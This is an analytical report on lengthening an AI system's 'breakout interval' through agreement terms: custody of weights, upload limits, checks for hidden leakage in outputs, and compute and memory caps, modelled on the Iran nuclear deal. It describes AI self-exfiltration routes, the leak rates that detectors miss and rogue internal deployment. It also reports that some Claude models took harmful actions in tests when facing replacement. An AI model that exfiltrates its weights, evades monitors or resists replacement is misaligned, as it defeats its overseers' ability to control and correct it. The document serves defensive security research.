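# Terms in human–AI agreements that lengthen the breakout interval

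## What a breakout interval is and how an agreement can set it

The breakout interval of an AI system is the time from its first violation of an agreement with humans to the moment it would hold an irreversible advantage if nobody intervened. An irreversible advantage is a position from which humans can no longer stop the system or restore the earlier balance without unacceptable losses. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where a country's "breakout time" is how long it would need to make enough material for its first bomb. A long interval gives people time to notice a violation and undo it. An agreement can lengthen the interval through individual terms that restrict what the AI may have or do.

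"Agreement" has two senses here. It can mean a negotiated deal, in which humans offer an AI system something in return for accepting restrictions that it could refuse. It can also mean operating conditions that a developer or government imposes without asking the system. No binding treaty with an AI exists, and most of the evidence on how restrictions work comes from imposed conditions. The published treaty drafts do not fill this gap, because both *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) are proposals for agreements between governments. The difference between the two senses matters less for the length of the interval than one might expect, because a cap on hardware slows a violating system by the same amount whether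 or not the system consented to it.

### The test

Humans need time as well. They have to detect the violation, decide what it amounts to and what to do about it, and then do it. The sum of these is the response time, and an agreement passes the test when

breakout interval > detection time + decision time + time to act.

The breakout interval starts when the first violation occurs, not when it is discovered, so each day a violation goes unnoticed leaves less time to respond. Negotiators can lengthen the interval with restrictive terms, and they can shorten the time needed to detect a violation and respond through better monitoring and decisions prepared in advance.

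### How the 2015 Iran deal set a breakout time

Negotiators can pick a breakout time first and then work out the terms needed to achieve it, as with the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran concluded in 2015 with the United States, five other powers and the European Union. A former US nuclear security official explains in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* that the American team was instructed to lengthen the time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. The deal is "effectively" no longer in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), since the United States left it in 2018 and Iran then stopped observing its limits in stages.

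Breakout time is the enrichment work still needed to produce a set quantity of weapons-grade uranium, divided by the rate at which centrifuges do that work. That quantity is the "significant quantity" used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, which for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent of that isotope, and weapons-grade material about 90 percent. Gas centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. The size of the stock and its enrichment level determine how much work remains, and the number and type of centrifuges determine the rate.

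Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, calculated Iran's breakout time in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute fact sheet published shortly before the deal. Specialists measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and making one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000. An IR-1, Iran's first-generation centrifuge, delivers at best one unit a year. With 9,000 machines running, Iran would have needed 5,000/9,000 of a year, or six to seven months. Starting instead from the tonnes of gas it had already enriched to 3.5 percent would have cut the time to three months. If Iran had also switched on its other 9,000 or so machines, the time would have fallen to four to six weeks.

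The deal capped all of these inputs. The limits stand in its technical annex, *Nuclear-related measures*, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) hosts.

| Input | Before | Cap | Duration of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | about 10,200 (some 19,000 installed) | 5,060, all IR-1 | 10 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | nearly 20 percent, until an interim deal in 2013 | 3.67 percent | 15 years |

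The US government said in the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* that the terms would lengthen the breakout interval from two or three months to at least a year, for at least ten years. Heinonen's method gives a similar result, since 5,060 machines that each do one unit of work a year would take just under twelve months to do 5,000 units. This is only a rough check, because the permitted 300 kilograms would shorten the time somewhat, while real IR-1s, which averaged between 0.75 and 1 unit a year, would lengthen it. Breakout times are calculated with a model, so they vary with the machine speed assumed. For the 6,500 machines that press reports then expected, Heinonen got seven to nine months, depending on the stock left in the country. He was not satisfied and wanted to know which parameters Washington had used. Former officials also disagree on the starting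 point, which Defense One gives as "on the order of weeks".

The cap on enrichment level is the least intuitive of the three. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 20 percent, the centrifuges must remove 965 of the other atoms, leaving 28. To get from there to 90 percent, they must remove only about 27 more. Counting atoms only roughly approximates separative work, but it shows why enriching to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort of reaching weapons grade, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts it. Before the interim deal, Iran held about 200 kilograms of gas enriched to 20 percent, nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. A violator with such a stock did that work earlier, perhaps legally, so it needs less time after the violation.

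Since the inputs combine into a single number, negotiators can trade them against one another. Defense One compares them to sliders, because an agreement can allow more stockpiled material and fewer centrifuges while keeping the same breakout time. From year 11 to year 13, the deal allowed Iran to bring in advanced centrifuges if it removed old ones of equal capacity. If a new model was seven times as efficient, Iran had to remove seven IR-1s for each new centrifuge it started up, which would keep the breakout time above twelve months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. This flexibility can reduce an agreement's usefulness cost, meaning the legitimate work that its terms prevent, slow down or make more expensive. A party that badly needs one input can keep more of it and give up something it values less.

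A cap on running centrifuges would have meant little if Iran could have reconnected its idle ones. So the deal also required Iran to remove the surplus centrifuges and their piping and store them under seals that alert the IAEA to tampering.

The one-year breakout time was bound to shrink because the deal's limits had expiry dates, and Iran's growing knowledge shortened it even sooner. US State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that a later return to the limits would have restored a breakout time of less than a year, because Iran had by then learned to run better centrifuges. Iran could ship out uranium and dismantle machines, but its engineers would have kept that knowledge.

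### How long the response takes

Whether a year is enough depends on how long detection and response take. Heinonen estimated that if Iran had made no attempt at concealment, the IAEA would have noticed within two weeks at worst, and its board would have needed another week or two to take formal action. If Iran had concealed its work, inspectors would have depended on environmental samples, whose analysis takes at least two months, and a second round and Iran's explanations would have taken another month. He thought this would leave governments three or four months to act. For suspect sites that Iran had not declared, the EEAS text gives Iran and the IAEA 14 days to reach an arrangement, a joint commission up to 7 more to advise, and Iran 3 to comply, so inspectors could wait as long as 24 days for access.

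Deciding how to respond to a violation may take longer than detecting it. The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* divides the response into detection, decision and action. It predicts "interpretation wars" over each piece of evidence among governments that have just celebrated an agreement and don't want to find it broken. Small violations are the hardest to decide on, because a state that breaks an agreement gradually may never do anything on a given day that justifies a confrontation. Heinonen calls this "creep-out". His example is Iran's stock of uranium gas enriched to 3.5 percent, which was above the agreed 7.5 tonnes in every IAEA report under the interim deal.

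The IAEA's standard for detection is looser than the test requires. Its safeguards glossary, which the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes, says that detection time should roughly match the time a state needs to turn diverted material into weapon components. An inspectorate that only just met this standard would raise the alarm at about the moment the components were ready, leaving no time to decide or act. In practice, inspectors aim to verify highly enriched uranium every month, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports, and Iran has kept them from doing so since June 2025. The deal's 12-month target in effect compensated for the time lost to slow institutions.

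An agreement can also make the breakout interval longer than it needs to be. Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, pointed out that American forces in the Persian Gulf could launch air strikes within days of clear evidence, and concluded that there was little practical difference between 6, 12 and 24 months of breakout time. By this reasoning, once the interval comfortably exceeds the response time, further months add burdens but little safety. That conclusion depends heavily on clear evidence and a prompt decision, both of which the sceptics doubt.

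### What the number leaves out

Breakout time measures capacity, not intent. According to Crisis Group, Iran's breakout time had been below six months for four years without Iran rushing to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association makes the same point about 2020, when Iran's breakout time was shrinking but Iran was telling inspectors in advance about each step over the limits. This is partly a strength when the concept is applied to AI. A misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with those of the people it should serve, has the same breakout interval as a well-behaved system with the same access. Humans can therefore set the interval without first determining which kind of system they have, which they may have no reliable way to do.

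The length of the breakout interval also depends on the endpoint chosen. After a country has enriched enough uranium for one bomb, it still has to convert the gas to metal, shape the metal into a core, and build the core into a device that fits on a missile. In June 2020, leaked accounts of an Israeli assessment put Iran six months from producing the material and about two years from building a weapon. With the same centrifuges, the interval is therefore about four times as long if it ends with a weapon. A single untested bomb is of limited use, so the endpoint could also be a small arsenal, which would take longer still.

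Even the amount of material used to calculate a breakout interval is a convention, and arguments about it are partly about budgets. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that the IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as significant, while the US Department of Energy counts 4. It adds that adopting the lower figure would require about twice as many inspections, which the IAEA can hardly afford.

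### From centrifuges to an AI system

An AI system trying to gain an irreversible advantage would need some combination of seven things, each of which an agreement could restrict.

| What the system would need | What for | Term that restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | To run where humans do not control it | Human custody of the weights |
| Hardware | To run copies of itself, or train a successor | Caps on compute and hardware memory |
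| Money | To rent machines and pay for services or people | Caps on capital |
| Greater capability | To outdo the people and tools that watch it | Bans on self-modification |
| A way to act in the world | To turn plans into effects | Human approval of external actions |
| Coordination among its instances (its running copies) | To carry out tasks too large or too well guarded for one | Separation of duties |
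| Continuity of plan | To pursue over weeks what no single session can finish | Limits on persistent memory |

Weights and money are like Iran's uranium stock, because the system needs no further time to acquire what it already holds when it breaks the agreement. Hardware is more like the centrifuges, because it determines how fast the system can work. Human approval and separation of duties have no good counterpart among the three Iranian caps. They make a step depend on another party, so the delay lasts until that party agrees or the system deceives it or finds a way around it.

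A violating system would not need all seven on every route, meaning every sequence of steps that leads from the violation to the advantage. It would take the quickest route open to it. So the breakout interval is the duration of the fastest route, and slowing any other route does not lengthen it. The Iran negotiators faced the same constraint. A US account of the deal, which USIP (the United States Institute of Peace) reproduces, lists four pathways they had to block: enrichment at Natanz, enrichment at Fordow, plutonium from the Arak reactor, and a covert programme. The deal's twelve-month breakout estimate covered only the declared enrichment plants. The Congressional Research Service points out that the US government thought Iran more likely to use secret plants.

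The time a route takes is the sum of its steps, except that when steps can run at the same time, only the longest of them counts. US intelligence estimated that Iran would need about a year to make the material and about a year for everything else a weapon requires. Iran could do both at once, so the estimate for a finished weapon was about one year, not two.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has two routes to breakout. It can copy its weights out (10 days) and then gather money and hardware (50 days), for a total of 60 days. Or it can stay on the developer's machines and misuse the access it already has, which takes 20 days. The interval is 20 days, the length of the faster route. A custody term that doubles the first route to 120 days leaves the interval at 20. An approval rule that instead adds 100 days to the second route raises the interval only to 60, because copying the weights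 out is then the faster route.

The nuclear comparison is imperfect, and the differences mostly make the AI case harder. *AI Breakout Time* (2026), which proposes an AI pause modeled on the Iran deal, notes that a capable model helps to build the next one, whereas enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. The last stretch before breakout may therefore go much faster than the first. Growth in uncapped inputs also shortens the interval. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading and a following state that both pause AI development while their computing hardware keeps growing. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months, even if neither side had cheated until then. The model is illustrative, assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months,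 and concerns states, but the interval would shrink in a similar way under any human–AI agreement that capped capability and let hardware grow.

Software, unlike uranium, can also be copied. Inspectors can weigh a uranium stock and notice when some is missing, but stealing a copy of a model's weights leaves the original in place, so finding the original doesn't rule out theft. The thief can then make more copies, and there is no equivalent of shipping surplus uranium abroad or diluting it.

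Nobody has agreed on a quantity that marks the end of the interval for AI. The 25 kilograms are a convention, but inspectors, negotiators and Iran could all calculate with them. The usual terms for AI are descriptive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which looks at AI agreements between states, considers a case where briefly breaking the rules at scale wins "a decisive strategic advantage before others could respond", which has no unit. From the same facts, someone who ends the interval at the first copy of the weights outside human control might put it at days, while someone who ends it when that copy controls enough machines and money to survive an attempt to shut it down might put it at months.

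## Human custody of the model's weights

Under a custody term, humans hold every copy of an AI system's weights, and the system, staff and outsiders all need these custodians' authorisation to make or move a copy. The term covers the files used to serve customers, as well as backups, versions saved during training and variants adapted to particular tasks. An escaped system could run from many of these additional copies.

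Human custody of the weights slows the routes to breakout that begin with the AI running outside human control. While a system runs on its developer's machines, people can cut its network access, restore an earlier version or switch off the power. They lose those options once a working copy runs on computers they cannot find or have no authority over. That copy can make more copies, so defenders need to stop the transfer before it finishes. An incomplete set of weights is generally useless, so they can still succeed if they notice the transfer when it is nine-tenths done and cut the connection.

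A copy of the model that gets out still has to find hardware, open accounts, pay for services and keep itself running. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for such abilities, reported in 2025 that success on some component tasks of self-replication had risen in controlled settings from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. AISI added that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several of these steps in a row undetected. That judgement may not hold for long if the trend continues. As the later steps get easier, transferring the weights accounts for more of the total time this route takes, so that time depends more on human custody.

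### How long a transfer takes

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave the computers that hold the weights. It sets a minimum time for copying a model out over the network:

transfer time = size of the weights ÷ permitted outflow.

A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). If outgoing data is limited to 10 GB a day, transferring the weights takes 100 days. Compressing the weights shortens the transfer in proportion, so halving the file size cuts it to 50 days.

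Ryan Greenblatt's *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) is an early statement of the idea, where exfiltration means copying data out without permission. Most secrets, such as emails or source code, are small files that can be copied out in seconds, but model weights are very large, which gives the defender an advantage. Even an attacker who controls every server cannot send more data through a connection than it can carry. The limit therefore works without anyone having to recognise the violation or outwit the violator, which matters if the violator is an AI system more capable than its guards. However, the equipment that enforces the limit must sit where the system cannot reconfigure it.

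The limit also has to apply to all outgoing connections together. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, distinguish leaks by speed. Fast exfiltration is over before any human can intervene, for example because 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each of those servers had its own limit of 10 GB a day, they could send out the 1 TB model in about a quarter of an hour, because each would need to send only 100 megabytes (MB). Intermediate exfiltration takes days or weeks, long enough for a security team to detect it and perhaps step in. Slow exfiltration takes months or years, by which time the stolen model may have lost its value.

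A good egress limit turns fast exfiltration into intermediate exfiltration, so that people have a chance to respond. Slow exfiltration is less reassuring here than in commercial security. A rival company gains little from stealing a model that is two years out of date, but an AI system of that age may still gain a great deal from escaping, unless humans have become better at containing systems like it in the meantime.

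### How low the limit can go

The 100 days in the example depend on an outflow of 10 GB a day, and a developer with many customers may need far more. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post that accompanies a 2026 study of text compression, estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. An egress limit that let all this text through would delay a thief by one day. These are rough guesses, extrapolated from the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. A commenter on the post, using other public figures, put both a data centre's daily output and the size of the weights at 1 to 10 TB. With those ranges, the transfer would take between 2.4 hours and ten days.

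One day is the worst case, since it assumes that the violator uses the entire connection and customers receive nothing. Another commenter asked whether anyone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Someone surely would, so a violator trying to stay hidden could take only part of the traffic, and at a tenth of it the transfer would take ten days. But a system that can finish within a day may not try to hide if it expects humans to take longer than that to decide on a shutdown. A limit also has to leave room for peaks in demand, and at quiet times a violator could use that spare capacity without displacing customers.

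Developers can tighten the limit without turning customers away by compressing the text before it leaves, because text compresses much better than weights do. The most effective methods use a language model on both sides of the connection to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the sender transmits only the information needed to correct the prediction. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured this on real chatbot conversations in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the study behind the post. A general-purpose language model reduced the conversations to 18 percent of their original size, and versions tuned to the topic of the conversation reduced them to 9 percent. On mathematics and programming problems, asking the model to rewrite its own answer as briefly as possible reduced the size to between 3 and 4 percent.

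The post converts these ratios into worst-case transfer times for the 1 TB model and for a private 100 MB "adapter", a small set of extra weights that an organisation trains to customise a public model.

| What leaves the secure computers | 1 TB model, 1 TB of text a day | 100 MB adapter, 1 GB of text a day |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed text | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| Text compressed with a language model | 5 days | 12 hours |
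| The same, tuned to the topic | 10 days | 1 day |
| Answers rewritten as briefly as possible | 20 days | 2 days |
| Ten yes/no answers per problem, if this worked every time | 250 days | 25 days |

The adapter's times are short because the file is small, and smaller models weaken upload limits in the same way. Greenblatt gave about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break into the data centre physically, and about 60 percent that they would at least be a useful line of defence. He later added that the idea looked somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to favour smaller models. This is partly offset by newer models writing long chains of reasoning before they answer, since that text can stay inside the data centre.

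His post also shows how much depends on the compression ratio. If a future model with 100 TB of weights wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on Earth, the books would take up about 10 TB at 0.1 bits per token, but about 100 TB, as much as the model itself, at one bit per token. An experiment reported with the post got below one bit per token, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures.

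The delay also shrinks as business grows. The commenter who estimated traffic at 1 to 10 TB made what he called a naive extrapolation that Google's output might have grown about sixteenfold in eight months. A developer that raised its limit in step with such growth would cut the transfer time to a sixteenth, unless its models grew too. An agreement should therefore set the transfer time, as the Iran negotiators set a breakout time, and require the permitted outflow to be recalculated whenever the model changes.

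### What developers have put in place

The most detailed public account of such measures comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, it announced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains how the main ones work. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key and give a reason. A second person must approve the request when it is made, so a thief who has taken over one employee's account still has to get past someone else. The permission expires automatically.

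Anthropic described its limits on outgoing data as preliminary. Security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual, and the company expected to eventually make the limits so tight that even an intruder deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It also said that it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Setting the limits forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which was an unplanned benefit.

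The account is incomplete as evidence about custody of an AI that breaks an agreement. Anthropic built the controls against people: criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It placed sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers out of scope, and a capable model running inside the company may resemble a sophisticated insider more than an outside criminal. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, while tightening review of the code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure. Using Claude saves time, but an agreement would have to specify which safeguards the AI may help maintain.

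Custody also extends to other companies' buildings, since developers run models on rented machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that host them, and that Anthropic is probably not meeting its commitments on this point. Anthropic requires its partners to apply equivalent controls, but it is hard for an outsider to judge whether they do so well enough.

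Later documents say more about the risk that a model might steal its own weights. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 treats "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as a separate pathway to harm. In a policy framework of June 2026, Anthropic classes unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". The company has not published the number needed to calculate a transfer time. The 2025 report gives no figure for the permitted outflow, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some material from its public version so that attackers don't learn too much about current protections. That is reasonable, but it means that outsiders cannot make the kind of calculation for Claude that Heinonen made for Iran's centrifuges. A custody term in an agreement would therefore need an inspector who can see the figure.

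An incident from April 2026 gives some idea of response times. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, then used it to run models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but by then the path had been open for weeks. If a theft of weights took as long to detect, a one-day transfer would finish before anyone noticed, while a 100-day transfer would leave ample time to stop it. The company presumably watches its weights more closely than its contractors' access keys, so the comparison may be too pessimistic.

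### Checking outputs for hidden leakage

A developer can close most outgoing connections, but not the one that carries answers to customers. A server under hostile control could hide data in answers that look ordinary. To check for this, the developer can log each answer, rerun a random sample on a separate trusted machine and compare the results. Rounding differences between machines occasionally change a word, and these changes are hard to tell from deliberate ones.

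Rinberg and colleagues calculated how much information could pass such a check. For an open model with 30 billion parameters, the limit was under 0.5 percent of what the server could otherwise send, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower. With 1 TB of weights and 1 TB of daily traffic, the transfer would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The bound holds only if the logs and the checking machine are trustworthy and there is no other way out. It also does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

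A low limit on hidden data still needs an alarm that rarely goes off by mistake. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, designed one that adds up weak evidence over many answers. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that normal traffic keeps resembling the traffic used to set it up. They tested it on four open models with 1,000 simulated streams of answers for each setting. It caught one kind of leak every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and never raised a false alarm. The 2025 paper had left open how to combine evidence across answers. When they turned its method into a simple alarm that sounds at the first highly suspicious token, it missed this leak entirely and went off on every innocent stream.

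Slower leaks by a better-informed attacker were harder to catch. On one model the new alarm detected every stream at two of the three leak rates tested, while on another it detected none within 250 answers. The fastest leak that went entirely undetected carried about 0.03 bits per token. At 500 billion tokens a day, roughly the 1 TB of daily text assumed above, 1 TB of weights would take about a year and a half to leak, even if every answer carried hidden data, but a password would take a few answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think such rates may be slow enough to protect most of the weights but offer no protection for small secrets.

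### What custody costs in useful work

Two-person approval takes a little staff time, and lossless text compression takes a little extra computing but leaves every answer intact. With tenfold compression, the 10 GB a day in the original example could carry 100 GB of text, a tenth of the traffic estimated for OpenAI. A developer that served only that much text could keep the transfer time for a 1 TB model at 100 days. That limit may not matter for a system that works for a few hundred researchers, but a public chatbot would have to turn away most of its users.

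To serve everyone under a much tighter limit, the developer has to send less information per answer. The ten-question experiment by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues shows what is lost. A small model, Claude Haiku, first attempted a problem and wrote ten yes/no questions about its own solution, such as whether a particular step was correct. A larger model, Claude Opus, answered them, and Haiku revised its solution. Since Opus can work out Haiku's questions itself, only the ten answers need to leave the secure computers. They take ten bits, while a full answer from Opus takes thousands.

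The researchers took the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, and counted how many Haiku solved after the exchange. Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent of them on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. The researchers also ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions, with no input from Opus.

| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers itself | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
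| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA (science, multiple choice) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Most of the gain came from making Haiku check its own work. The answers from Opus added nine percentage points in geometry and at most about five and a half elsewhere, and on two benchmarks Haiku did slightly better without them. The 72 percent figure comes from only 12 problems. In 31 percent of the successful cases, Opus had answered "yes" to every question. When the method failed, Haiku had often checked each step of an approach that was wrong from the start, or asked whether to add optional notes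 to a program that had a bug.

The set-up also favored the method, because Opus saw the correct answer before replying. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains. Results on the harder benchmarks improved more when Opus also wrote the questions, reaching 51.5 percent in programming, but in real use the small model would have to ask its own questions. All the tests had answers that could be marked right or wrong, so nobody knows how the method would do on advice or long documents.

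At ten bits per problem, users lose between 28 and 77 percent of the stronger model's advantage on easier tasks and between 62 and 93 percent on harder ones, which are the main reason to run the stronger model. According to the companion post, the method is not ready for production. For a developer with 1 TB of weights and 1 TB of daily text, ordinary compression gives a delay of about ten days with almost no loss of quality, and brief rewriting gives perhaps twenty. Longer delays currently require serving fewer users or giving worse answers.

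### Where custody does not reach

Custody is impossible once a developer has published the weights. Anyone can download OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, and no later agreement can recall the copies. The transfer time for such a model is zero. Anthropic also says that people with the weights can probably remove a model's safeguards with a little further training. A custody term therefore has to take effect before publication. One drawback is the loss of everything that outside researchers and companies would have done with their own copies.

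Custody of the weights also doesn't slow an AI that misuses its developer's own computers. Such a system has no need to move its weights, so it may never trigger the egress limit. Greenblatt raises this as a remaining concern about hackers, who could run a model unmonitored inside the data centre they had broken into. He thinks this is considerably less bad than a full theft but could still cause "huge problems". Anthropic's analysis of sabotage risk lists "persistent rogue internal deployment" separately from self-exfiltration. If working from inside is quicker than moving the weights, extra days of transfer time don't lengthen the breakout interval.

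### Custody as protection for the AI

A custody term can also require humans to preserve the weights for the system's benefit. In November 2025 Anthropic pledged to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly because some Claude models, in tests, had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. A model whose weights will be kept after its retirement may have less reason to secretly copy them elsewhere, though no one has shown that the pledge changes how models behave.

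In a negotiated agreement, humans could offer to preserve a model's weights after its retirement in exchange for custody. Humans would have more copies to guard, but a retired model serves no customers and needs no outgoing connection. Its developer can keep the weights on disconnected disks, where the permitted outflow is zero and a thief would have to carry the disks out of the building.

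## Caps on compute and hardware memory

Weights on a disk can do nothing until someone loads them onto chips, so an agreement can slow an AI system by limiting its hardware as well as by guarding its weights. Hardware limits also apply when the system stays on its developer's machines, a case that guarding the weights does not cover. An agreement can limit the total operations in a training run, the processing capacity available at one time, or the memory on the chips.

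A cap on total operations limits how capable a successor the system may train. Operations are counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A cap on processing capacity limits operations per second, which limits how fast the system can train a successor and how many copies of itself it can run at once. Draft treaties express this cap in H100-equivalents, each equal to the speed of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip rated at 990 trillion operations per second. A cap on memory limits how large a model the system can run at a useful speed, because the model's weights must fit in the chips' own memory.

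*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements between states, treats total operations and speed as two ways of defining a compute threshold. The two affect the breakout interval differently because a system that breaks the agreement will ignore a limit on total operations. Its training run will then take as long as its chips need, so only the caps on capacity and memory physically slow it.

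The limit on total operations still matters because it determines how much of the work the system can do legally before the violation. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the agreement allows 10²⁴. Even if the system can build on the largest legal model, it still has 99 percent of the work to do. By contrast, when Iran held a stock of 20 percent uranium, about nine-tenths of the work of enriching it to weapons grade was already done.

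### The most fully drafted clause

The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, has drafted the most detailed compute clause so far, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft binds states, initially the United States and China, and puts no obligation on any AI. Its numbers are still useful for a human–AI agreement, since a training run takes the same time on the same chips whoever starts it. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 gives these limits:

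| What the draft limits | Threshold | Rule above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10²² FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor it |
| Further training of an existing model (post-training) | 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| A cluster of AI chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must be in a monitored facility |

The July 2026 conference version keeps the limits of 10²², 10²⁴ and 16 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab may have a cluster of about that size.

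MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but its example agreement limits training FLOP instead. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers can calculate FLOP before training a model but learn what it can do only afterward, when it may be too late to contain. The paper concedes that nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model would take. The drafters therefore set the ban's threshold below the compute used to train some near-frontier models of 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the ban allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much.

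The draft originally measured clusters by speed alone. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small, unregistered clusters. A cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, as much as 16 H100s have, must also register. MIRI estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of spreading a run this way, but the estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates to sizes nobody has tried. The May summary and the main text of the July version still mention only the 16-chip limit.

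### How long a forbidden training run takes

The length of a run follows from the cap on capacity:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip).

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so an H100 may do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, some 40 percent of its rating. At that speed the draft's thresholds correspond to the following times:

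| Training run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |

In practice, a run on 100,000 chips would take longer than these figures, because very large clusters lose time to coordination and a run also needs preparation. MIRI's estimate for the small cluster is shorter, at 730 days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 16 H100s, because it assumes that the chips reach half their peak speed and use less precise 8-bit numbers, which they process twice as fast. MIRI adds that a two-year run would be longer than any so far and that someone might detect it.

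For a human–AI agreement, the number of chips the AI could seize matters more than the number it is allowed to use. If an AI is allotted 16 chips in a data centre with 100,000, and only a scheduling program keeps it from using the rest, its training time is seven hours plus however long it needs to get past the program. A compute cap would therefore need to keep the AI's chips physically separate, as with Iran's idle centrifuges, on their own network with no connection to the rest. The cap would also have to cover computing power the AI could rent elsewhere if it had money.

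### What fits in the memory

A system that is already capable enough to be dangerous may not need a successor, only somewhere to run. Memory is then a tighter constraint than compute. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so holding the 1,000 GB of weights in the earlier trillion-parameter example takes at least 13 chips.

Each instance also needs working space for the text it is processing, but many instances can share one loaded set of weights. Their number is therefore

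instances = (total memory − size of the weights) ÷ working space per instance.

Loading the trillion-parameter model onto 16 chips leaves 280 GB free. If each instance needs 10 GB, an invented figure, 28 can run at once. With 24 chips, 92 could run. Increasing the memory by 50% more than triples the number of instances, so a cap only slightly above the size of the weights allows far fewer instances than a looser one. All the instances share the chips' processing capacity, so each works more slowly as their number grows.

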